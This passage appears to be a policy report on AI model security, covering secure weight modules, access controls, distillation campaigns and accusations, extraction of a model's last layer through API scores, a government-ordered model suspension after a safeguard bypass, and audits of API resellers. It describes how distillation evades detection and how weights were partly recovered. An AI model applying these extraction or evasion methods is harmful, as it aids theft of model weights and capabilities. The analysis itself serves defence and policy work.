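*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more specialized device, called a secure weight module, for models that the most capable states might try to steal. It would store the weights and run the model inside a single tamper-resistant enclosure. The module would accept prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

The module would perform only the fixed set of operations needed for inference, with no operating system, drivers or hypervisor. This would remove many of the components that today's protected areas rely on, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that the simpler device's main security properties hold, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

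In the proposed design, the weights are stored in write-once memory. A separate area holds prompts, intermediate results and answers, and the fixed connections between the two areas provide no path for the weights to leave. An independent monitor checks that the chip performs only permitted operations.

Banks and other organizations already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold cryptographic keys, but those contain relatively simple chips. A secure weight module would need the computing power of a full GPU in a similar enclosure. The proposal aims for a performance loss below 10%. A very large model may not fit on one chip. The enclosure would then have to hold several chips, or the connections between modules would also need protection.

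Tamper resistance is another unsolved problem. The existing US standard was not designed to withstand attacks by major states, so the module would need stronger defenses against drilling, power analysis and electromagnetic measurements. Leading firms estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years from production.

Engineers have to be able to fix firmware, but an update changes the measurements that a key-release service checks against expected values. In current systems, the hardware vendor usually controls the module's keys, which a government or a rival company might not accept. A buyer would still have to trust the factory not to add a hidden circuit.

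Even a perfectly secure enclosure has to return the model's answers, which reveal something about the model. Designers of hardware security modules had decades of cryptographic research on which operations are safe to allow, but no comparable research exists for AI inference. Possible defenses include returning less detail, adding noise to the answers and monitoring for suspicious patterns of requests. Each may make the model less useful to honest customers, and none has yet been shown to prevent an outsider from using the answers to train a close imitation.

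## Who gets to use a model, and what can be copied through its answers

Anyone who wants to imitate a model by collecting its answers first needs access, like any customer. The provider has to decide whom to give access before it knows how they will use the answers.

### What a provider can see of a customer

Providers learn about customers from sign-up details and traffic. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how Anthropic tries to keep its Claude models out of mainland China. Users need a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address. In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

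| Question | What the provider can record | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the customer? | Network address, phone number, billing address | Whether someone elsewhere is sending requests through that address |
| Who holds the account? | An ID document and a selfie, if it asks for them | Whether that person is the one using the account |
| Who owns the company? | Company registers and the customer's own statements | An ultimate owner whom nobody has disclosed |
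| What is the customer doing? | Prompts, answers, timing and volume | Who receives the answers afterwards |

Resale is the largest gap in access controls. Many developers in China buy access to Claude through unauthorized resellers, often at about 10% of the official price. Anthropic sees the reseller's network address and account, not the customer's. Qian found that the customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. If Anthropic bans an account, the reseller can replace it within hours.

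ID checks make replacement accounts more expensive, but someone can pass a check and then hand the account to someone else. Qian cites the precedent of Worldcoin, an identity project based on iris scans, where a black market sold other people's scans for under $30. People who sell their identities may later be blamed for fraud they did not commit.

Stricter checks also turn away honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

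### Chinese-owned customers in Singapore

Some Chinese companies use American AI models openly. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with suspected ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that the list restricts the Defense Department's own purchases, and export law does not stop an AI company from serving a listed firm's subsidiary.

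The three leading US providers have different policies, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* and Qian.

| Provider | Chinese-owned customers outside mainland China | What the policy relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Allowed in markets that include Singapore and Hong Kong | Terms that forbid using the answers to train rival models |
| OpenAI | Some allowed, in places where it can enforce its safeguards | Monitoring for misuse |
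| Anthropic | Barred if companies based in China own more than 50%, directly or indirectly | Finding out who the owners are |

OpenAI told the Financial Times that nationality alone should not decide access. Under its policy, OpenAI knows whom to suspend because a registered subsidiary has a name and a contract, but a suspension comes only after the copying has happened. In June 2026 it cut off API users linked to Alibaba over suspected copying. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed this only after the newspaper contacted it.

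Anthropic's ownership rule, in force since September 2025, is meant to prevent the problem at sign-up, but a company that is 49% Chinese-owned passes, as does one that hides its owners well enough. The rule also did not prevent what Anthropic considers the largest copying campaign against it, which allegedly used false accounts in the spring of 2026.

The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions at home. It proposes that AI resellers and business customers disclose their owners at every link in the chain, and that regulators track individuals as well as companies. These measures would help with subsidiaries like those in Singapore, but a reseller that already uses false identities would presumably file false disclosures too.

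### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Someone who distills a rival's model writes many prompts about a chosen skill, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to produce similar answers.

A developer that owns the teacher can also use its probabilities. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 97% and "Sydney" 2%. An outsider who receives only text sees just "Canberra", so they learn less from each answer and need more of them.

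The teacher's written reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because it shows the student how to reach them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student generates many answers and training favors those with high scores. The student then learns from its own attempts and might surpass the teacher at the task.

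### How providers detect it

A single distillation prompt can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full, which many honest customers might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers (automated systems that sort requests) to look for attempts to extract reasoning, and other tools to look for coordinated accounts.

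The alleged Alibaba campaign illustrates why a limit on each account would not be enough. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A busy programmer could send that many alone. Together, however, the accounts sent about 640,000 a day.

Resellers make distillation harder to detect because they combine the traffic of many customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Comparing records with other companies can help, since the same buyer may appear on several platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against unauthorized distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University (2026), which criticizes the US campaign against distillation.

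A buyer can also avoid contact with the provider by buying conversations that other people have had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route harder to stop than direct querying. The prompts come from real users with real tasks, so the traffic contains no unusual pattern to detect. Resellers can collect these conversations because every prompt and answer passes through their servers. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers earn their real profit this way, but nobody has verified how common it is. Several datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face with no clear origin.

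### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made the year's first major accusation on February 12, in a memo to a US House committee. It wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the accounts' origin, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News.

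On February 23, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. It said it had traced each campaign with high confidence.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and rewording politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronized timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
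| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, and vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

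The accusation against Alibaba came in a letter to two US senators dated June 10. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026), Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters, and it had also not responded when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

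In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

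The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they hold the records that would prove their claims on their own servers. Anthropic's February post lists kinds of evidence but omits the underlying data. Still, the accusations come from more than one source. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House, notes that Google and xAI have made similar ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency and other agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on September 8.

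The most independent evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using US models to generate training material, and companies selling software to automate the work. They are good evidence that the practice is common in China, but not that any particular company ran a campaign with false accounts.

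Distillation itself is legal. Providers object to breaches of their terms and to fake accounts, and the US government makes a similar distinction. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation as vital to open AI development while accusing Moonshot of copying. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert campaigns that amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

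### How much a student can learn

Anthropic argues that the accused labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls on chips remain useful. Reuters concludes that distillation could weaken those controls by letting Chinese developers build on work already done on American chips. Both could be true if distillation reduces the need for chips without eliminating it.

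If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens of data for distillation. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens of general text, so the exchanges could not have replaced that stage, but they would be a very large dataset for the later stage, in which a model learns skills such as coding with tools. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model described improving the reasoning of smaller models with about 800,000 training samples, produced largely by R1.

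Distillation therefore seems most useful to a developer that already has a capable general model and wants to add particular skills. Reuters reports that it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do. According to ASIS International, the White House warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled products can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A model that matches its teacher on a few tests may still be much weaker elsewhere.

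Kimi K3 is a difficult case for both sides. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. A model trained only to imitate Fable would be unlikely to surpass it, so Moonshot probably contributed a good deal itself. Fable was also available for less than three weeks before Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, withdrew it on June 12 under a government order and restored it on July 1. That could have been enough time for some late training, especially if Moonshot could switch models as quickly as MiniMax allegedly did, but not for developing a model of K3's size. Answers from earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

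In *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Stan (2026) writes that the founder of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. This policy hints at how developers themselves value distillation. The clearest test of its effect would be to train the same model twice, with and without the collected answers, and compare the results. None of the accused companies appears to have published such a comparison, and the providers cannot run it without their rivals' models and data. The share of Chinese progress due to distillation is therefore unknown.

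### Recovering the weights exactly

A distilled student behaves like its teacher but has its own weights. Exact extraction recovers the teacher's weights from its answers. In 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities spent under $20 to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage.

The last layer of a language model turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

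scores = W × h

Here h is the list of internal numbers and W is the table of weights in the last layer, with one row for each token. Ada has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens but only 1,024 numbers in h, so every list of 50,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns of W. After collecting enough lists, the researchers could work out the number of columns, which is also the length of h. They could also recover W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

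The method depended on the API returning more than text. OpenAI let customers see the scores of the most likely tokens and adjust the scores of tokens they chose. By combining the two features, a customer could recover the scores of the other tokens. The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI, for instance, stopped the adjustments from affecting the displayed scores.

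The attack recovered only one of the model's many layers, which was not enough to run a copy. The team estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. Restricting the scores was an effective fix, and few customers needed them. This restriction does much less against distillation, because the student model can learn from the text that customers pay for.

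### From exporting weights to granting access

US export controls on AI began with chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to model weights. Its rule required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally revoked the rule in November 2026.

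A rule on exporting weights would not have covered distillation even if it had been enforced, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's machines. Kevin Wolf, a former US official responsible for export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API is not exporting it. He mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, as one way to update the law. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

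The government had already tried to control access to two models directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

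The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and disabled both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

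Anthropic's existing checks were designed for purposes other than establishing citizenship. A phone number and billing address suggest where a customer lives, but a French student in Boston may have an American phone number and bank card, and an American in Singapore may have neither. Matching a selfie to a driver's license confirms a customer's face and name, but usually not their citizenship. Passports would have worked better, but Anthropic had asked only selected users for any identity document.

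Business customers were even harder to sort. If a bank builds Claude into a tool for its programmers, Anthropic sees the bank's key but not which programmer typed the request. The National Law Review article warned companies that access could be restricted even when a foreign employee used the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. Complying without a full shutdown would have required every such company to check its own staff and report the results, which none could have done on a Friday evening.

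A list of approved organizations is easier to enforce. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Such a list suits a model with few users but not one open to the public.

### The case for the order and against it

The government's concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* also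 cites a Semafor report, based on one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that the standard applied to Fable would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every bypass. In later tests, the company found that older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

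If the bypass was the main concern, these tests are a strong argument against the order, although Anthropic ran them itself. Banning foreigners was also a poor remedy, because an American criminal could have used the bypass too. If the main concern was Chinese access to Mythos, the tests are mostly irrelevant and a restriction by nationality makes more sense. Even then, a group that had gained access under a false identity would probably have passed a nationality check.

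The shutdown helped the Chinese developer Z.ai commercially, which the government presumably did not want. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday, after it released a new open model and told customers that frontier AI should not be subject to withdrawal. Companies can keep their own copy of an open model's weights, so they cannot lose access overnight.

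The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published include earlier government testing of new models, faster warnings about bypasses and joint research, but none covers how to verify a customer's nationality.

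## Whether the customer gets the model it pays for

Customers also have to trust the provider. The model name and token count that accompany an answer come from the company that collects the payment, or from an intermediary that may profit by delivering less than the customer paid for.

### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues turn service integrity, the goal that customers get the model and the bill they agreed to, into two conditions. For every request x in the customer's workload:

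D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

M\* is the model in the contract, and S is whatever the service actually runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so S(x) and M\*(x) each stand for the probabilities of all possible answers to x. D measures how far apart these two distributions are, and ε is the largest difference the parties agree to tolerate. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually processes, π is the published price formula, and c is the bill.

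A service can break these conditions in several ways:

- A cheaper model answers under an expensive model's name. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this substitution if it affects all requests and dilution if it affects only some.
- The provider compresses the weights more than it admits, which can make answers worse.
- The service changes the request or the answer, for example by adding instructions or dropping the start of a long conversation.
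- The service reports more tokens than it used. Reasoning models make this easy to hide, because customers pay for reasoning they cannot see, which is often more than ten times as long as the answer.
- An intruder takes over an intermediary's software and does any of these things without the operator's knowledge.

Some failures are accidental. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider might redirect requests to another model when the requested one is overloaded. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It excluded the most likely tokens from selection, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

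### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a model for its name is a poor test. Cai and colleagues told three models, in a one-line instruction, to say they were Meta's Llama, and they generally complied. A single answer also proves little, because a good model sometimes answers badly. Auditors therefore collect many answers from the service and compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

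Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. Suppose an auditor asks each source twice for three colors. The trusted copy answers "red blue green" and "red blue yellow", and the service answers "blue red green" and "blue red yellow". The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same word. The trusted copy's answers match each other in two positions, and so do the service's. Across the two sources, answers match in only 0.5 positions on average. The test adds the two similarities within sources and subtracts twice the similarity between them:

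difference = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3

To see whether 3 is unusually large, the auditor ignores where the answers came from and regroups them. The two other ways to split the four answers into pairs give differences of 0 and −3. The true grouping has the largest difference, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are far too few to tell.

Gao and colleagues used about 250 answers from each source, ten for each of 25 prompts, and set the false alarm rate at 5%. In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that in the middle case it caught the altered model about 77% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues tried the test on compressed versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, no better than chance.

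The test also needs trusted answers to compare against. If the weights are public, an auditor can produce these by running the model independently. If the weights are secret, the answers can come only from the provider. A customer can then compare a reseller's answers with the official API's, or the official API's current answers with its past ones, but cannot check whether the official API ever ran the advertised model.

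### What audits have found

In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models at one of nine companies. Meta publishes the weights for these models, and eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, which the paper discloses. The test cannot identify the cause of a difference. Perplexity's answers varied unusually little, which could reflect either a different model or a setting that reduces randomness. The services and models have changed since, so the result is weak evidence about the same companies today.

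In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot checked companies that host its open model Kimi K2. Karvonen and colleagues report that at some of these companies, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version.

Audits of resellers have found larger problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 research papers. The study tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers with a fingerprinting method, which matches a model's style of answering against a library of known models. Eleven matched the wrong model. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the method missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24.

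In the audit, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprinting method identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either the method missed three substitutions, or the resellers ran the right model and something else, such as changed settings, lowered its accuracy.

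Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways. Their classifier identified only 13% of the answers labeled GPT-5 from the worst gateway as GPT-5's, against 97% from the official API. They also told models a preference, changed it midway through a 25-turn conversation and asked about it at the end. When they requested GPT-4o, the official API returned the new preference in all five runs, but one gateway did so in only two. The gateway may have dropped part of the conversation or used a weaker model.

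The newest of these audits, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the genuine models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones often get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave results detectably different from the genuine model's for at least one of the two models, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the resellers were not a random sample, so the link between price and quality is plausible but unproven.

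Repeating the audit 11 to 18 days later changed the verdict for 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model. One reseller that charged the official price passed the audit for Astra in the first round and failed it in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, its service sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. This would be consistent with sending some requests to an older model. Customers of resellers would therefore need to repeat the audit regularly.

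Dilution, in which a provider substitutes another model for only some of the answers, is much harder to detect than full substitution. *KBF* (2026), which introduced the kind of question that Wu and colleagues used, reports catching all 155 substitutions it tried, with no false alarms on 16 genuine services. Wu and colleagues simulated a service that replaced some of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model in the same family. Their test flagged the service only 4% of the time when it replaced a quarter of the answers, and 78% of the time when it replaced half. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors need questions that look like ordinary traffic.

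### Harmless differences

The simplest check, running the same request on a trusted copy and flagging any difference, would accuse honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model, software and input produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even with random word choice switched off. The cause is rounding, which also makes training runs impossible to repeat exactly. The rounded result depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference may change one token, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

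Honest providers may also vary the amount of randomness, discourage repetition or add default instructions, often without documenting these settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much this weakens an audit. It adjusted two older tests to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. One was the two-sample test, and the other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks how the service's answers rank in likelihood among many from a trusted copy. Given 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers.

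*API-TAIL* detects a substitute model by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. A setting can shift all the answers a little, so the method first corrects for that shift and then counts the unlikely answers that remain. In tests on 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It caught 10% dilution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, for less than $0.16 in API charges per audit. In one of the other three conditions, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the method never detected the dilution. The method also needs the weights, so it cannot audit closed models.

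Choosing ε takes judgment, even with better statistics. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one model, switching to another common software package changed the results about as much as compressing the model's working memory. They treated the compression as a fault and left the other package out of their main set of honest configurations. Another auditor could reasonably accept both. A contract that names only the model doesn't settle which configurations are acceptable, so a customer who cares would need it to specify the precision and software as well.

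### Evidence the provider can supply

A cooperative provider can supply stronger evidence than its answers alone. The methods differ in cost and in what they establish.

| Method | Cost | What it shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | A batch of answers fits the trusted model | A trusted source of answers, but no help from the provider |
| Token check | About 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression | The right model chose the tokens with the right settings | The weights and, usually, a shared random seed |
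| Activation fingerprint | Two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, and typically 5–20 bytes of extra data per token | The right model processed the text | The weights, and fingerprints from the provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 13 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters | A particular set of weights produced the result | A provider that generates the proofs |
| Hardware attestation | A slowdown of almost nothing to about 40% | Approved software started on genuine hardware | A provider that offers it, and trust in the chip maker |

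The token check uses the seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens match, and the auditor can examine the rest for signs of a different model. For open models, a customer can run this check without the provider's help by requesting answers with randomness turned off.

An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing a text. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the summaries. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen words, so two tokens can be enough. But the fingerprint does not show which model wrote the text, so a provider could let a cheap model write the answer and then run the genuine model over it to obtain a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this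 removes the incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to run the expensive model. However, they also note that processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating one, so some incentive may remain.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and it can keep the weights secret. It is therefore attractive for closed models, but far too slow. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take:

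803 × 2,000 = 1,606,000 seconds ≈ 18.6 days

Someone would also have to confirm that the weights in the proof belong to the advertised model. Attestation is therefore the most practical option for closed models today, even though physical attacks can forge its reports.

Some providers have reduced the evidence they offer. Token probabilities would make audits more sensitive, but in March 2025 Anthropic did not return them and OpenAI returned only the 20 highest. These restrictions protect a provider's weights from extraction, but they also make it harder to check which model the provider is serving.

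### Checking the bill

None of the methods in the table verifies the bill by itself. For that, a customer can compute the expected charge and compare it with the fall in the account balance. Lin and colleagues use this formula:

expected charge = new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Cached tokens are parts of the input that the service has processed recently and usually bills at a discount. Most of the gateways charged the expected amount for GPT-4o, but one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

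A reseller can bill accurately for the tokens it reports and still overcharge by reporting too many. At all six resellers whose balances Wu and colleagues could read, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. But five of the 20 resellers reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. One of the five was among the six with readable balances, and it charged for the extra tokens. Whether the other four did is unknown because their balances could not be read.

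For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while two resellers counted 4,416, including 4,224 cached ones. Suppose new input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input $0.50:

official: 36 × $0.000005 = $0.00018

reseller: 192 × $0.000005 + 4,224 × $0.0000005 ≈ $0.00307

The input would cost about 17 times as much through the reseller. The same surplus would add less than 1% to a 100,000-token document, so it matters most to customers who send many short requests.

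The surplus tokens may be real, since a reseller that adds long hidden instructions to every request does process more tokens. Wu and colleagues could not tell this apart from false counting. Taken literally, the definition of service integrity would allow such a bill as long as the instructions barely changed the answers, because the price would match the tokens processed. A customer would want a stricter condition that limits the bill to the text it sent and any additions the seller disclosed.

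Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer has no independent count. Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a system in which the provider commits to a fingerprint of every reasoning token and an auditor checks samples. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in tests, but it too needs the provider's cooperation.

### Compromised gateways

A gateway has to decrypt each request before relaying it, so encryption does not protect requests from an intruder who controls the gateway. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran their gateways on the same open-source program or a close derivative, so a single flaw could expose many of them at once. Wu and colleagues cite a flaw in LiteLLM that could reveal the keys a gateway stores without affecting the answers.

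Wu and colleagues looked for suspicious packages, commands and links in 3,332 answers to harmless programming requests and confirmed no cases of planted content. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but an attacker could wait for a more valuable target, such as an agent that handles passwords. Earlier research on agent gateways, which they cite, found malicious changes.

In the first round of testing, four resellers returned tool calls, which are instructions for the customer's software to perform an action, even though the requests had forbidden them. One reseller accounted for 24 of the 30 calls. The calls were to a dummy tool that did nothing, and none appeared in the second round, so a fault in translating between formats is as plausible as an attack. Either way, the customer's software should reject any call it did not permit.

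A provider could sign each answer so that the customer would notice if a gateway changed it. The signature would also have to cover the request as the provider received it. Otherwise, a gateway could add its own instructions to the customer's request and pass on the resulting answer with a valid signature.

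## How failures combine, and how to find the stage at fault

An answer can reach the customer exactly as the provider sent it and still be wrong because of something that happened months earlier in a chip factory or a training run. Tampering at one stage affects later stages, so an answer is sound only if every stage it relies on is sound. Someone trying to divert a chip or a model, by contrast, needs only one route that works.

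### How the risk of tampering adds up

Suppose an answer relies on six stages: the chip, the server's firmware, the training, the weights file, the inference service and the reseller. If each stage has a 95% chance of being free of tampering, and the stages fail independently, the chance that all six are sound is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

That leaves about a one in four chance of tampering at some stage, although each stage looks fairly safe by itself. Some of that tampering would never reach the customer, because a later stage can stop it, for example by refusing a file whose signature does not match.

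The weakest stage usually matters most. Five stages at 99% and one at 80% give a total of 76%, almost the same as six at 95%. Raising the weak stage to 96% would bring the total to 91%, while making the other five perfect would bring it only to 80%. An attacker who can identify the weak stage will target it first, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence of how well a stage would withstand a deliberate attack.

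The calculation changes when stages share a supplier or when someone adds another check. The table starts from the same six stages at 95%. The added check catches 80% of the tampering that would otherwise get through.

| Situation | Chance that no tampering gets through |
|---|---|
| Six independent stages | 74% |
| One supplier causes every failure at two of the stages | 77% |
| One supplier causes every failure at all six | 95% |
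| Six independent stages, plus a shared supplier that nobody counted, with a 2% chance of failure | 72% |
| An independent second check at one boundary | 77% |
| The same check, but half of what it should catch comes from a flaw that also blinds it | 75% |
| An independent second check at every boundary | 94% |

Sharing a supplier can raise the chance that every stage holds, because fewer separate things can go wrong, but it also makes the stages fail together. Six independent stages that each fail one time in 20 would all fail at once about one time in 64 million, while six that depend entirely on one supplier would all fail one time in 20. A customer who relied on one stage to catch another's failure would then have no working stage left.

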